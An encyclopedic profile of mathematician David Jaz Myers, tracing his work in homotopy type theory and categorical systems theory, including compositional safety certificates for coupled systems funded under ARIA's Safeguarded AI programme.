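# David Jaz Myers: from homotopy type theory to the mathematics of safeguarded AI

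## Career, posts and collaborators

David Jaz Myers is a mathematician who works in category theory, the study of how mathematical structures map to one another and fit together. Myers is a research scientist in the Oxford office of the Topos Institute, a non-profit that develops mathematics and software for scientific modelling, and leads a project in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The mathematician John Baez, who follows the programme from outside, wrote in Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025) that it plans to build software in which people can specify a system precisely, let an AI design it, and then verify that the design meets the specification. Proving this requires first describing the system, its surroundings and how its parts act on one another in a language exact enough for proofs, which is the work that brings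 pure mathematicians into AI safety. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency asked its theory teams to define such languages, and Myers's team is to supply a framework in which experts and computers together build an auditable model of the surroundings an AI system will work in. Baez (2025) reported in *Safeguarded AI Meeting* that 50 of the programme's category theorists and software engineers met in Bristol in August 2025.

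### Three ideas the work depends on

A category consists of objects and arrows between them that one can compose. For example, towns and the routes between them form a category. A route from Oxford to Reading followed by a route from Reading to London is a route from Oxford to London, staying put counts as a route, and a journey of three legs is the same route however one groups the legs. Mathematicians more often have in mind sets and functions, or spaces and continuous maps, but any objects and arrows that compose in this way form a category.

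A double category has two kinds of arrow between its objects, and squares that show when the two kinds are compatible. In the leading example in *String Diagrams For Double Categories and Equipments* (Myers, 2016), the objects are sets and the arrows are functions and relations. For instance, a function from a firm's staff to its departments sends each person to exactly one department. Emailing is a relation on the staff, since one person may email many colleagues or none, and sharing a budget is a relation on the departments. A square joins the function to these two relations if and only if every email is between people whose departments share a budget. In Myers's later work on systems, the objects are interfaces, and the two kinds of arrow are maps between interfaces and interactions between them.

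An open system is a system with an interface through which it takes inputs and shows outputs, so that one can couple it to others. Much of science studies closed systems, which need nothing from outside, but a cell dies if one takes it away from everything beyond its walls, as Myers (2020), in *Double Categories of Open Dynamical Systems (Extended Abstract)*, pointed out. The worked example there is a population of rabbits, r, which breed at a rate α and fall to predators at a rate β:

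dr/dt = αr − βr

Foxes, f, breed at a rate γ and die at a rate δ:

df/dt = γf − δf

Each population is an open system, since it shows its size and leaves its rates for something else to set. To couple them, let the number of foxes fix the rate at which rabbits die, β = cf, and let the number of rabbits fix the rate at which foxes breed, γ = kr, where c and k are constants. Substituting gives

dr/dt = αr − cfr and df/dt = krf − δf

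which is the Lotka–Volterra predator-prey model, a standard one in ecology. The two original equations did not have to change. All the new information sits in the coupling, and Myers's systems theory treats the coupling as a mathematical object in its own right, separate from the things it couples.

### From Oberlin to Oxford

Myers studied at Oberlin College from 2012 to 2017. While there, he gave a talk on recursion to the philosophy department in 2015, co-wrote a paper on reasoning by similarity for the Cognitive Science Society's 2016 conference, and completed the paper on string diagrams in December 2016. String diagrams represent calculations as pictures of strings and beads, and they are appealing because one can bend the strings and slide the beads without changing the answer. André Joyal and Ross Street had proved this for a simpler kind of structure. Myers extended the diagrams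 to double categories and proved that it holds there too. His proof cuts a diagram into rectangular tiles and uses theorems of Robert Dawson and Robert Paré on when such tiles fit together into a single composite. Four rectangles arranged around a fifth like a pinwheel have no composite, so Myers also had to show that a reasonable diagram never forces that arrangement.

Baez had suggested turning a set of notes into this proof, and Emily Riehl, a category theorist at Johns Hopkins University, read the drafts. Myers took part in the Kan Extension Seminar that Riehl ran in spring 2017 and started a doctorate under Riehl the same year. The thesis, "Symmetry, Geometry, Modality", dates from 2022, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *David Jaz Myers* and Riehl's list of students in *Teaching*. It is about geometry in homotopy type theory (HoTT), a formal language for mathematics in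 which types behave like spaces and proofs of equality behave like paths.

Myers then took a postdoctoral post in 2022 at the Center for Topological and Quantum Systems at NYU Abu Dhabi. According to *David Myers* (NYU Abu Dhabi), his work there was to use homotopy type theory to give an axiomatic foundation to topological quantum computing, in which a computer would calculate by winding particles around one another.

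Before his job at the Topos Institute, Myers was one of four research associates at its Berkeley campus in the summer of 2021, while still a doctoral student. *Get to know our Summer Research Associates* (Fong, Libkind and colleagues, 2021) describes his task as finishing an introductory book on categorical systems theory, which uses category theory to describe how systems are built from parts. The book still had not reached a publisher in 2026. Two more posts for the Topos blog followed that autumn, on enriched categories as dynamical systems and on the subject of the book.

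Myers's appointment to the Oxford post dates from August 2024 at the latest, and probably from that spring or summer, but no public notice gives the day it began. In March 2024 members of Topos spent three days with Oxford's computer science department. The programme in LocalCharts' *Systems Theory and Systems Practice Discussions* (2024) lists Myers as giving the first lecture and organising the second day, but the visitors included guests as well as staff, so Myers may not yet have been on the staff. In April Myers spoke at a workshop of the Abu Dhabi centre, which is consistent with still being employed there but does not prove it. On 30 August the Topos Institute's *Postdoc job openings in Topos Oxford, UK* (2024) invited applications from people who wanted to work with Myers, and the call for one of the two posts used the words "our researcher". Myers repeated the invitation three days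 later from a Topos address, in *Two post-doc positions at Topos Research UK* (Myers, 2024). The Oxford office was due to open in October. A year later, the Topos Institute's *Open position* (2025) listed the office's research team as Myers, Owen Lynch, Xiaoyan Li, Jason Brown and José Siqueira.

### Two lines of work at once

The dates of Myers's papers and talks suggest that he did not switch fields in 2024, although his list of employers alone makes it look as if he went from being a geometer working in HoTT to a systems theorist with a safety grant.

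The systems line goes back at least to 2018, when Myers gave a talk called "What is a Thing?" at MIT's category theory seminar. The slides (Myers, 2019) start from Galileo's argument about falling bodies. If heavy things fell faster than light ones, a light stone tied to a heavy one should hold it back, yet the pair weighs more than either stone and should fall faster than both. The contradiction depends on counting the tied stones as a single thing, and Myers asked what about tying makes them one. The proposed answer is that pulling on part of a thing brings the rest with it or, more generally, that a constraint on one part constrains the others.

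To make this precise, Myers defined a system as the collection of its possible behaviours, and a part as what one sees of each behaviour when watching only that part. A behaviour q of part Q is compatible with a constraint on part P if at least one behaviour of the whole system has Q doing q while P obeys the constraint. It ensures the constraint if P obeys it in every behaviour of the whole system that has Q doing q. If two wheels share a rigid axle, the left wheel rolling forward ensures that the right wheel does too, whereas on separate axles the left wheel's motion is only compatible with the right wheel rolling forward, and there is little reason to call the pair one thing. The slides also contain a proposed measure of this, the share of Q's behaviours that a constraint on P rules out, divided by the share of P's behaviours that it rules out.

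In November 2018 Myers, David Spivak and Brendan Fong posted "Behavioral Mereology" (mereology is the study of parts and wholes). The paper develops the idea as a logic, in which "compatible with" and "ensures" become versions of "possibly" and "necessarily" that pass from one part of a system to another. This work was not really about AI safety. The slides do ask what a neural network "sees", just after asking what a chimpanzee sees, but both questions belong to a list of places where the notion of a thing might matter. Another of the opening questions, how to set up a system that makes or maintains the things we want, is closer to what Safeguarded AI would later fund.

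Myers's first recorded work on HoTT is a talk at Carnegie Mellon University in the same year. From then on, Myers alternated between HoTT and systems theory. A paper on HoTT came in 2019. In 2020 Myers gave four talks on open dynamical systems and two on HoTT, and in 2021 gave four talks on HoTT and spent a summer in Berkeley on the systems book. Myers continued the systems work while in the quantum computing post, lecturing on "doctrines of dynamical systems" at a large American mathematics meeting in 2023, and continued to work on type theory as well as systems after moving to Oxford. The Topos Institute's *Postdoctoral Researcher [UK-2025-CCMP]* (2025) advertised a one-year post working with Myers on the theory of coupled systems. Four months later, the Topos Institute's *Postdoctoral Researcher [UK-2026-TTT]* (2026) advertised another post with Myers, on a two-year type theory project.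 Its goal is a single formal language for writing down a mathematical theory and then reasoning inside the universe of objects that the theory generates.

Myers was employed in Abu Dhabi to work on HoTT and did systems theory alongside it, but systems theory became the main job in Oxford in 2024. The 2016 paper studies double categories for their own sake and contains no theory of systems, so it shows only that Myers worked with double categories before applying them to systems.

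Myers connects HoTT and systems theory through a general aim, which the Topos Institute's *David Jaz Myers* describes as working out "what it means to be a thing", what shapes people's ideas of things can have, and what difference those shapes make to thought and practice. The page from Abu Dhabi has the same phrase, and the 2021 Berkeley introduction has a version of it, along with Myers's belief that a mathematical metaphysics is possible. An aim this broad could cover a great deal of mathematics, so on its own it proves little, but it fits these two subjects rather well. HoTT is largely about what it takes for two things to be the same, and systems theory is largely about when several things make up one.

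The 2018 talk and the thesis also share a technique. A topos is a category rich enough to do logic in. The talk places the behaviours of a system in a topos to reason about them there, and the thesis does geometry inside a higher-dimensional relative of a topos. This is the better evidence of the two, because it concerns method and does not depend on how Myers describes the work.

### Collaborators

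David Spivak, now on the ARIA project's team, was the first of Myers's regular co-authors. After "Behavioral Mereology", he and Myers wrote two papers in 2020 on Dirichlet polynomials, which have terms like 3^y rather than the y^3 of ordinary polynomials. The main device in Myers's 2020 paper on open systems, the generalised lens, also comes from Spivak. It is a pair of maps, one sending outputs forward and one sending inputs back.

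Sophie Libkind was a doctoral student at Stanford when she and Myers were both in Berkeley in the summer of 2021. Myers had already thanked her in 2020 for noticing that one way of coupling open systems was a known construction on automata, the cascade product. Their main joint work, *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025), presents the general framework for coupled systems that the ARIA project draws on.

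Baez called that framework Myers's "baby", but the programme of the March 2024 meeting in Oxford listed both Matteo Capucci and Myers as its developers. Capucci leads a separate ARIA project on the logic of such systems. He and Myers later wrote *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026), on how to assemble a safety certificate for a whole system from certificates for its parts.

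With Michael Lambert and Evan Patterson, Myers corrected a choice made in Myers's 2020 paper. In many double categories, one kind of arrow composes exactly, while the other obeys the rules of composition only up to a harmless relabelling. The 2020 paper had treated interactions between systems as the exact kind. In *Twisted double functors and loosely discrete opfibrations*, Lambert, Myers and Patterson (2026) wrote that Myers "clearly" should have chosen the other kind, and they built the tool which that choice requires. They kept the idea of organising systems by a double category of interfaces, which they call the "centerpiece" of Myers's work on systems.

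Myers's co-authors on HoTT are different people. Hisham Sati and Urs Schreiber worked with Myers on a 2023 paper for *Communications in Mathematical Physics* that describes the gates of a topological quantum computer in HoTT. Zyad Hassan and Myers wrote up a theory of group extensions in Cubical Agda, a language in which a computer checks the proofs. With Mitchell Riley, Myers wrote "Commuting Cohesions" (2023), about spaces that carry two kinds of geometric structure. The nLab, a wiki that category theorists maintain, gives orbifolds as an example that needs both kinds. Orbifolds are spaces that are smooth except at points where a symmetry folds them onto themselves.

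## Geometry inside homotopy type theory

In HoTT, every mathematical object belongs to a type, and the type determines what makes two of its objects the same. Two whole numbers are the same if one can prove them equal. To identify one three-element set with another, one pairs off their elements. There are six ways to do this, and each is a different identification. The identifications of x with y themselves form a type, written x = y, so one can also ask whether two identifications are the same, and so on without end.

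Identifications behave like paths because one can reverse an identification of x with y, or follow it with an identification of y with z. Swapping two elements of a set identifies the set with itself, much as a loop connects a point to itself.

The comparison fails for geometry, as two versions of the circle show. The homotopy circle has one point and one freely added identification of that point with itself. The ordinary circle consists of the pairs of real numbers with x² + y² = 1. One can travel continuously around the ordinary circle, but two of its points are the same only if their coordinates agree, so it has no loops of identifications. A topologist would expect to get the homotopy circle from the ordinary one by treating continuous paths as identifications. *Good Fibrations through the Modal Prism* (Myers 2019) points out that this cannot even be stated in plain HoTT. A geometer therefore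 cannot use theorems about the homotopy circle to learn about the ordinary one.

### Shulman's modalities

In *Brouwer's fixed-point theorem in real-cohesive homotopy type theory* (2015), Michael Shulman fixed this by letting a type have geometric structure and identifications independently of each other. Operations called modalities connect the two, each keeping one aspect of a space and discarding the rest.

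The shape modality, ʃ, keeps what survives continuous deformation. A path in a type X is a function γ from the real line to X, and a type is discrete if all its paths are constant. The shape ʃX is the discrete type obtained from X by identifying γ(0) with γ(1) for every path γ. More exactly, ʃX comes with a map from X, and every map from X to a discrete type factors through it in exactly one way. The shape of the line is a single point, and the shape of the ordinary circle is the homotopy circle. A companion operation, ♭ ("flat"), keeps the points of a space but discards the information about which are near each other, so it turns the line into the discrete set of real numbers.

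In Shulman's system every function is continuous unless one marks it otherwise. For example, to define the step function that sends negative numbers to 0 and all others to 1, one must decide whether an arbitrary x is negative. This requires the law of excluded middle (every statement is either true or false), which the system does not assume in general. Shulman therefore introduced "crisp" variables, on which a definition may depend discontinuously, and excluded middle holds for crisp statements. With these tools Shulman proved Brouwer's theorem that every continuous map from a disc to itself leaves some point where it was.

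### Modal fibrations

Topologists often study a complicated space by mapping it to a simpler one and looking at the fibres. The fibre of a map f from X to Y over a point y consists of the points x of X together with an identification of f(x) with y. If one wants to know the shape of X, it would help if the shapes of the fibres were the fibres of the map between shapes. In general there is only a comparison map:

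ʃ(fibre of f over y) → fibre of ʃf over the image of y in ʃY

Myers defined f to be a ʃ-fibration if this comparison is an equivalence for every y. The same definition works for any modality, which gives the general notion of a modal fibration. Modal fibrations became a central part of Myers's doctoral thesis, which NYU Abu Dhabi describes as a study of the geometry of higher groups.

The map that wraps the line around the circle, sending each angle θ to (cos θ, sin θ), is a ʃ-fibration. If θ is one angle in a fibre, the others are θ + 2πk for whole numbers k, so every fibre matches the integers. The matching depends on which θ one starts from, and θ cannot be chosen continuously all the way round the circle. Myers proved that a map is still a ʃ-fibration whenever the shape of every fibre matches one fixed crisp type, even without a choice of how they match.

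This gives a short calculation of a classical result. Applying ʃ leaves the integers unchanged, because they are already discrete, and shrinks the line to a point. The integers are therefore the fibre of a map from a point into the shape of the circle. The fibre of such a map over the point it hits is the type of identifications of that point with itself. So the loops in the shape of the circle correspond to the integers, which count how many times a loop winds round and in which direction.

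The inclusion of the origin into the plane is not a ʃ-fibration. Its fibre over (1, 1) is empty, so the shape of that fibre is also empty. The shape of the plane is a single point, so applying ʃ to the inclusion gives a map from a point to a point, whose fibre is a point. The comparison map therefore goes from an empty type to a point and cannot be an equivalence.

The map that sends each point of the Möbius band to its distance from the central circle fails more subtly to be a ʃ-fibration. Over any positive distance the fibre is a single circle that runs round the band twice, and over zero it is the central circle, which runs round once. Every fibre is a circle, so checking them one at a time reveals no problem. In Shulman's system, though, "for every y" covers a y that varies continuously, and as the distance shrinks to zero the outer circles wrap twice around the central one. Myers showed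 that the map becomes a ʃ-fibration if the endpoint zero is given a symmetry of order two, because the fibre there then also runs round the band twice.

### Groups and orbifolds

HoTT treats a group as the identifications of some object with itself. For example, the invertible n-by-n matrices are the ways to identify n-dimensional space with itself inside the type of n-dimensional vector spaces. A higher group is defined the same way, except that two such identifications may be equal in more than one way.

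*Modal Fracture of Higher Groups* (Myers, 2021) proves that every crisp higher group G sits at the centre of a hexagonal diagram of simpler pieces. These include ♭G (the group without its geometry), a cover of G whose shape is a point, and the "infinitesimal remainder", which is the quotient of G by ♭G. For the real numbers under addition, the map to the remainder sends a varying number to its differential, and two varying numbers have the same differential exactly when they differ by a constant. One can reassemble G from its remainder and its shape, given how the two fit together.

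The hexagon is the characteristic diagram of differential cohomology. Ordinary cohomology measures how a structure twists over a space as a whole, and the differential version also includes a differential form that measures the twisting at each point. Urs Schreiber had already obtained such hexagons outside type theory. Myers carried out the argument within type theory, and did so for groups in which the order of multiplication may matter.

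The application to ordinary differential cohomology is less complete than the general theorem. Myers assumed a sequence of types that classify differential forms rather than constructing it. The resulting diagram also differs from the classical one because de Rham's theorem, which represents real cohomology classes by differential forms, does not hold for every type.

*Orbifolds as Microlinear Types in Synthetic Differential Cohesive Homotopy Type Theory* (Myers, 2022) shows the gain from HoTT more clearly. The configurations of two unlabelled particles on a line form an orbifold, a smooth space whose points may have finitely many symmetries. Swapping the particles changes which one is where unless they coincide, in which case the swap is a symmetry of the configuration. The elements of a set cannot have symmetries, so geometers who start from sets must carry the symmetries along as extra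 data, and may have to replace an orbifold by an equivalent one before they can describe all the maps out of it. In HoTT a configuration is a two-element set F together with a function from F to the line that gives the positions. Its symmetries are its identifications with itself, and a map between orbifolds is just a function on points.

To say "smooth", Myers used synthetic differential geometry, a system of axioms in which calculus uses infinitesimals instead of limits. An infinitesimal here is a number ε with ε² = 0. The main axiom is that every function f on these numbers has the form f(ε) = f(0) + bε for exactly one b. To differentiate x², for instance, one expands

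(x + ε)² = x² + 2xε + ε² = x² + 2xε

and reads off the derivative, 2x. This looks impossible, since a non-zero ε would have an inverse, and dividing ε² = 0 by ε would give ε = 0. The argument does prove that no infinitesimal is non-zero. Without excluded middle, however, it does not follow that every infinitesimal is zero, and the axiom rules that out, because if zero were the only one then any b would do.

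A tangent vector at x is then a map from the infinitesimals to the space that sends 0 to x. One can always scale such a vector, but adding two of them requires a better-behaved space, such as a microlinear type, which shares the infinitesimal linear properties of the real line. Myers defined an orbifold as a microlinear type in which the identifications between any two points are "properly finite". Requiring them to be finite in the ordinary sense would be too strong. By the earlier results on fibrations, that would force the number of symmetries to stay constant across each connected piece, but in the example of the two particles it jumps from one to two.

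Myers justified the definition by proving that every proper étale groupoid, a standard presentation of an orbifold, satisfies it. So the definition covers the orbifolds geometers already use. The theorem does not show that every type satisfying the definition comes from one of these orbifolds.

### More than one kind of space

Shulman's system has a single notion of nearness, but common arguments in topology need two. For example, topologists can find the shape of a circle by covering it with three overlapping arcs, then drawing a dot for each arc and a line between two dots when their arcs overlap. The result is a hollow triangle, which has the same shape as the circle. This works because each arc and each overlap shrinks to a point. With only two arcs, the overlap would have two pieces, and the diagram would not have the circle's shape.

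The proof uses an object that is both continuous, like the circle, and combinatorial, like the triangle. In *Commuting Cohesions*, Myers and Riley (2023) designed a type theory in which a type can have several kinds of spatial structure, each with its own crisp variables and its own version of ♭. They used it to prove the covering theorem for smooth spaces in general, including those whose points have symmetries. They also gave conditions under which the modalities of two kinds of structure commute, and showed that smooth structure and the symmetry structure of orbifolds meet these conditions without any further axiom. This was a step toward treating orbifold cohomology inside type theory, which Myers and Riley did not fully develop.

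### Quantum gates

A topological quantum computer would wind particles called anyons around one another, and the braid formed by their tracks would determine the operation, or gate, applied to the stored data. The natural counterpart in HoTT is transport. If every point x of a type has another type P(x) attached, transport turns an identification of x with y into a reversible map from P(x) to P(y). When the points are arrangements of anyons and P(x) holds the quantum states for arrangement x, these maps are the gates.

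The hard part is finding the right P. Physicists describe the gates with the Knizhnik–Zamolodchikov equations, which come from a long chain of constructions in quantum field theory. In *Topological Quantum Gates in Homotopy Type Theory*, Myers, Sati and Schreiber (2023) used a known result to obtain the same gates from the cohomology of spaces of points in the plane. This requires only basic algebraic topology, so they could define P in HoTT and prove that transport in P gives the gates.

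A programmer could use such a definition to certify a quantum compiler. The compiler has to turn every program into a sequence of gates that the machine offers, and certifying it would mean proving that the sequence approximates the intended operation to within a stated error. Myers and colleagues wrote only that their construction "lends itself" to checking in cubical Agda, not that they had a working certified compiler.

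The paper is good evidence that HoTT can express a realistic physical model, but it tests no device and gives no evidence that anyone can build one. In 2023 it described topological quantum hardware as still to come, and the one attempt to build a topologically protected qubit as an apparent failure. A proof about P is a proof about a model of the gates, and the claim that real materials would follow this model rests on separate physical arguments by Sati and Schreiber. Those arguments also imply that the model is inexact, because a more refined kind of cohomology should predict corrections to it.

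### Choosing the axioms

Most of this work is synthetic mathematics, in which one writes down axioms for a kind of space and then reasons about such spaces almost as if they were ordinary sets. The choice of axioms is not always clear in advance. For the orbifold paper, Myers started from an established list and found partway through that the argument about compact sets needed another axiom. Under this axiom, if two sets A and B together cover the line, then every point has a small interval around it that lies wholly in A or wholly in B. In ordinary mathematics the rational and irrational numbers are a counterexample, but without excluded middle one cannot prove that those two sets cover the line.

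In the Topos Institute's *Liberating synthetic quasi-coherence from forcing* (2025), Myers looked for a systematic way to choose axioms. Every theory of a suitable kind has a universal model, which belongs to its own topos and has no accidental features. Any statement built from "and", "or" and "there exists" that holds in the universal model also holds in every other model. The universal model also has properties that involve "if … then", and these are the ones that need axioms. For example, every non-zero element of the universal local ring (a kind of number system used in algebraic geometry) has an inverse, but this is false in many other local rings.

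Ingo Blechschmidt had found that they all follow from a single scheme, a general form of synthetic quasi-coherence. Roughly, every part of the universal model can be defined in the simple vocabulary, with names added for the model's own elements, and a statement in that vocabulary is true exactly when it is provable. Blechschmidt's proof uses forcing, which depends closely on how the formulas are written and becomes very difficult in HoTT. Myers sketched a way to avoid forcing, using an extension property of maps between toposes that Ivan Di Liberti had proved. Myers called much of the account conjectural and identified a gap that still needs repair.

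The principle has better support than this new proof of it. Sterling and Ye (2025) derived all the axioms of synthetic domain theory, which studies the meaning of computer programs, from a countable version of quasi-coherence. Myers and Riley hope to design a type theory that works in every topos and includes the principle as a rule, so that nobody would need to assume it, but in 2025 they had not settled on a design. A colleague worked on a smaller part of the problem, how to write the theories down precisely, in the Topos Institute's *Geometric Type Theory, Done Two Ways* (2026).

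In the 2025 post, Myers also applies this approach of stating axioms and reasoning within them to scientific modelling. A modeller first writes a theory, which fixes what counts as a model, then builds a model within it, and only then computes. If the results conflict with the data, the modeller can see which assumption in the model to change, and can revise the theory too if no change to the model helps.

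## A theory of coupled systems and their safety certificates

Myers's systems theory also depends on a distinction that modellers often blur, between what happens inside a system and the interface through which it meets its surroundings. The main rule in Myers's *Categorical systems theory* (Topos Institute, 2021) is to keep the two separate and let systems affect one another only through their interfaces. Myers acknowledged that engineers already design hardware and software this way. The mathematics makes the rule exact enough to prove facts about a whole system from facts about its parts, as the simple example of a water tank shows.

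### A tank as a machine

Suppose a tank holds s litres, a whole number. Each minute i litres flow in, and half of what the tank held at the start of the minute, rounded down, flows out. The outflow is written ⌊s/2⌋. These two rules describe the tank completely:

view: v(s) = ⌊s/2⌋

update: u(s, i) = s − ⌊s/2⌋ + i

A tank holding 7 litres takes in 2 litres, releases 3, and ends with 6. The tank is a Moore machine, which consists of a set of states, a rule that updates the state on each input, and a rule that determines the output from the state.

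The view sends the outflow out and the update brings the inflow back in, so the two rules together form a lens.

Now let the outflow of tank 1 run into tank 2. To describe the pipes, one has to say what an outsider sees and what each tank receives. If the tanks release o₁ and o₂ and the outside supplies i, then

forward: (o₁, o₂) ↦ o₂

back: (o₁, o₂, i) ↦ (i, o₁)

Like each tank, this wiring is a lens, so composing lenses connects the tanks. If the tanks start at levels 8 and 4 with an inflow of 3, tank 1 releases 4 and tank 2 releases 2. The wiring sends the inflow of 3 to tank 1, the 4 to tank 2, and the 2 to the outside. The new levels are 8 − 4 + 3 = 7 and 4 − 2 + 4 = 6. The pair is again a Moore machine with one inflow and one outflow, so it can be used anywhere a single tank could.

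Spivak, Christina Vasilakopoulou and others began using lenses for this purpose. Myers generalised their approach in 2020 by leaving open what an update produces. If it produces the next state, the result is an ordinary Moore machine. If it produces a probability for each possible next state, the result is a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent choosing actions under uncertainty. If it produces a rate of change, the result is a system of differential equations like the one for rabbits and foxes. The wiring works the same way in all three cases.

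### Behaviour as maps between systems

Myers uses maps between systems to describe what the pair of tanks will do, since the wiring only specifies how to build it. A map from one machine to another sends states to states, outputs to outputs and inputs to inputs, such that updating and then mapping gives the same result as mapping and then updating.

A machine with only one state never changes. A map from such a machine to the two tanks picks out one pair of levels and one inflow, and the condition on maps requires the update to leave those levels unchanged. The map is therefore a steady state. For example, levels of 10 and 10 with an inflow of 5 are steady because each tank receives 5 litres and releases 5.

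A clock has states 0, 1, 2 and so on, and adds one at every tick. If it replaces the one-state machine, a map picks out a state sₙ and an inflow iₙ for every tick n. The condition becomes sₙ₊₁ = u(sₙ, iₙ), so the map is a trajectory.

A map from this clock can only describe a trajectory in which each next state is certain, so it can't describe a tank that leaks at random. *Clock systems for stochastic and non-deterministic categorical systems theories* (Lynch, Myers and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a clock that also produces a growing stream of random seeds. Maps from this new clock are the random trajectories that probability theorists already study.

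Defining behaviours as maps leads to a theorem about coupling. A single tank is steady when it releases exactly what it receives, so for inflow i the steady levels are 2i and 2i + 1. A table of the number of steady states, with a row for each inflow and a column for each outflow, has 2 where the inflow equals the outflow and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this table by itself as a matrix gives the table for two tanks in a row, which has 4 where the inflow equals the outflow. For inflow 5, the four steady states have 10 or 11 litres in each tank.

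Spivak proved in 2015 that steady states combine in this way. Myers extended the result to trajectories, periodic orbits and any other behaviour that consists of maps from a fixed system whose whole state is visible. Solving the parts and then coupling the solutions therefore gives the same answer as coupling the parts and then solving. Myers suggested that this might speed up the simulation of large systems with many repeated parts, but left the idea for later work.

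However, behaviours of the parts fit together only if their maps on the two interfaces agree with the wiring. Suppose tank 1 rests at level 10 with inflow 5, and tank 2 rests at level 6 with inflow 3. Each is a steady state of its own tank, but they are not a steady state of the pair, because tank 1 sends 5 litres to tank 2, which stays at level 6 only if its inflow is 3.

This is why the theory needs a double category, whose squares record when maps between interfaces are compatible with an interaction.

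### From the 2020 paper to DOTS

The 2020 paper already had this structure, and Myers developed it at greater length in the unfinished book. The paper covered systems that interact when the outputs of one set the inputs of another. Many scientific models are put together differently. Epidemiologists, for example, can draw infection as a process that turns one susceptible and one infected person into two infected people, and recovery as a process that turns an infected person into a recovered one. They combine the two diagrams by declaring that "infected" means the same population in both. This gives the standard SIR model of an epidemic (susceptible, infected, recovered) without feeding any output into an input.

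Libkind and Myers designed the double operadic theory of systems (DOTS) to include both ways of coupling, as well as a third in which systems share variables. They did not try to settle what a system is. Instead, anyone who wants to use the framework supplies a "systems theory" that answers six questions:

- What is a system?
- What is its interface?
- How can interfaces interact?
- How does an interaction combine systems into a new one?
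- What are the maps between systems, and between interfaces?
- When can one combine maps along the same interactions as the systems?

In the tank example, a system is a Moore machine, an interface is a set of possible inflows and a set of possible outflows, and an interaction is a lens. Lens composition combines the systems. The maps are those described above, and these maps combine when the squares exist.

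DOTS draws on two older approaches. In the first, a modeller lists the possible wirings in a structure called an operad and assigns to each interface the set of systems that have it. Each wiring is then an operation that combines several systems into one. DOTS also treats wirings as separate from the systems they act on. But a set of systems doesn't include maps between them, so the first approach leaves out steady states and trajectories, which are such maps. Baez and co-authors added maps in 2017, but only between systems with the same interface. This still excludes trajectories, such as a map from a clock to a tank, because the two systems have different interfaces.

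The second approach, in Kenny Courser's doctoral thesis *Open Systems* (2020), uses double categories and does allow maps between systems with different interfaces. It treats a system as an arrow from an input interface to an output interface, so systems join end to end. According to Libkind and Myers, this forces modellers to design an interface with a particular connection in mind. They point to a published diagram in which one species has two labels only because it will later connect to two species in another diagram. In DOTS the interface can stay as it is, and the splitting and joining happen in the interaction. The double label also works, so the advantage of DOTS is mostly convenience, since modellers can build a component before they know what it will connect to. Libkind and Myers also showed how to translate Courser's kind of system into theirs.

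Libkind and Myers used a structure called a symmetric monoidal loose right module, rather than the related algebras for double operads that the name suggests, because it made their constructions easier. They conjectured how the two correspond and postponed the formal comparison.

The 2020 formulation also needed repair, because it treated interactions as the kind of arrow that composes exactly. An interaction is in general a span, a set of linked pairs. Composing three spans produces triples written as ((a, b), c) or (a, (b, c)), depending on which two are composed first, and these are equal only up to relabelling. Myers had assigned systems to interfaces using an ordinary double functor, which sends each kind of arrow to the same kind.

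In July 2026, Lambert and colleagues built a replacement, a "twisted" double functor, which exchanges the two kinds. It sends each interaction to an exact operation on systems, and each map between interfaces to the looser collection of system maps that lie over it. DOTS had avoided the problem in a different way in 2025. The correction changes how the theory is set up but not calculations like those for the tanks.

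### Certifying the parts

Suppose now that a tank overflows above 10 litres. One could show that a row of tanks is safe by checking every combination of safe levels and permitted inflows, but each added tank multiplies the number of combinations. *Compositionality via 2-algebra* (Myers, 2026) gives this poor scaling as the reason for dividing an analysis among the components.

Few components are safe in all surroundings, so one has to check each under an assumption about what surrounds it. Amir Pnueli introduced assume-guarantee reasoning for this in 1985. Each component has an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs, and one component's guarantee can support another's assumption. Libkind and Myers listed the method as a next step for DOTS in May 2025, and Capucci and Myers worked it out in April 2026.

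Let φ(s) mean that state s is safe, α(i) that input i satisfies the assumption, and γ(o) that output o satisfies the guarantee. A machine is certified if

φ(s) and α(i) together imply φ(u(s, i))

φ(s) implies γ(v(s))

For a tank, let φ be s ≤ 10, α be i ≤ 5, and γ be an outflow of at most 5. A tank holding at most 10 litres keeps at most 5 and receives at most 5 more, so it ends the minute with at most 10, which proves the first condition. It also releases at most 5, which proves the second.

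Capucci and Myers noticed that the first condition has the same form as the update and the second has the same form as the view. A certified machine is therefore itself a kind of Moore machine, made from sets that carry a condition instead of from bare sets. Wiring is also a lens, so wiring can have a certificate too. It must satisfy two requirements:

- The guarantees of the parts, together with the assumption about the outside, imply the assumption of every part.
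- The guarantees of the parts imply the guarantee of the whole.

For two tanks in a row, the outside supplies at most 5 litres, which satisfies tank 1's assumption. Tank 1's guarantee of at most 5 litres satisfies tank 2's assumption, and tank 2's guarantee is the guarantee of the pair. By the composition rule, a system is certified if its wiring and all its components are certified. To prove this, one checks that composing certified lenses gives a certified lens.

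One tank has 11 safe levels and 6 permitted inflows, so checking its update case by case takes 66 checks, and checking two tanks separately takes 132. Checking the pair as a single system takes 11 × 11 × 6 = 726. For six tanks in a row, separate checking takes 396 checks and checking them as a single system takes 10,629,366. These figures leave out the few checks on the guarantees and the wiring. Since the tanks are identical, 66 checks would be enough for a row of any length. A tank is simple enough for the short proof above to replace these checks, so the saving matters for components that have no such proof.

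The certificate does not hold for an inflow of 6. The tank levels start at 10 and 10, then go to 11 and 10, 12 and 10, and 12 and 11. Tank 1 fails at once, and tank 2 fails two minutes later, when the water reaching it first exceeds 5 litres.

The rule also works for loops, where the reasoning may look circular. If each of two tanks empties into the other, tank 1 is safe because tank 2's guarantee holds, but that guarantee depends on tank 2 being safe, which depends on tank 1. The argument holds because a Moore machine's output depends only on its present state. If both tanks are safe now, both outflows are at most 5 now, so both tanks are safe a minute later. If tank 1 also receives one litre a minute from outside, the wiring fails its check because tank 1's inflow could reach 6. With both tanks at level 10, this extra litre would cause an overflow at the next step.

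A second rule, substitution, says that if a detailed model maps to a simpler one, a certificate for the simpler model gives a certificate for the detailed one. For example, a model that also tracks dye dissolved in the water maps to the plain tank by ignoring the dye, so its water level is safe under the same assumption about inflow. The older operad approach could express the composition rule, but substitution along maps that change the interface needs the double category.

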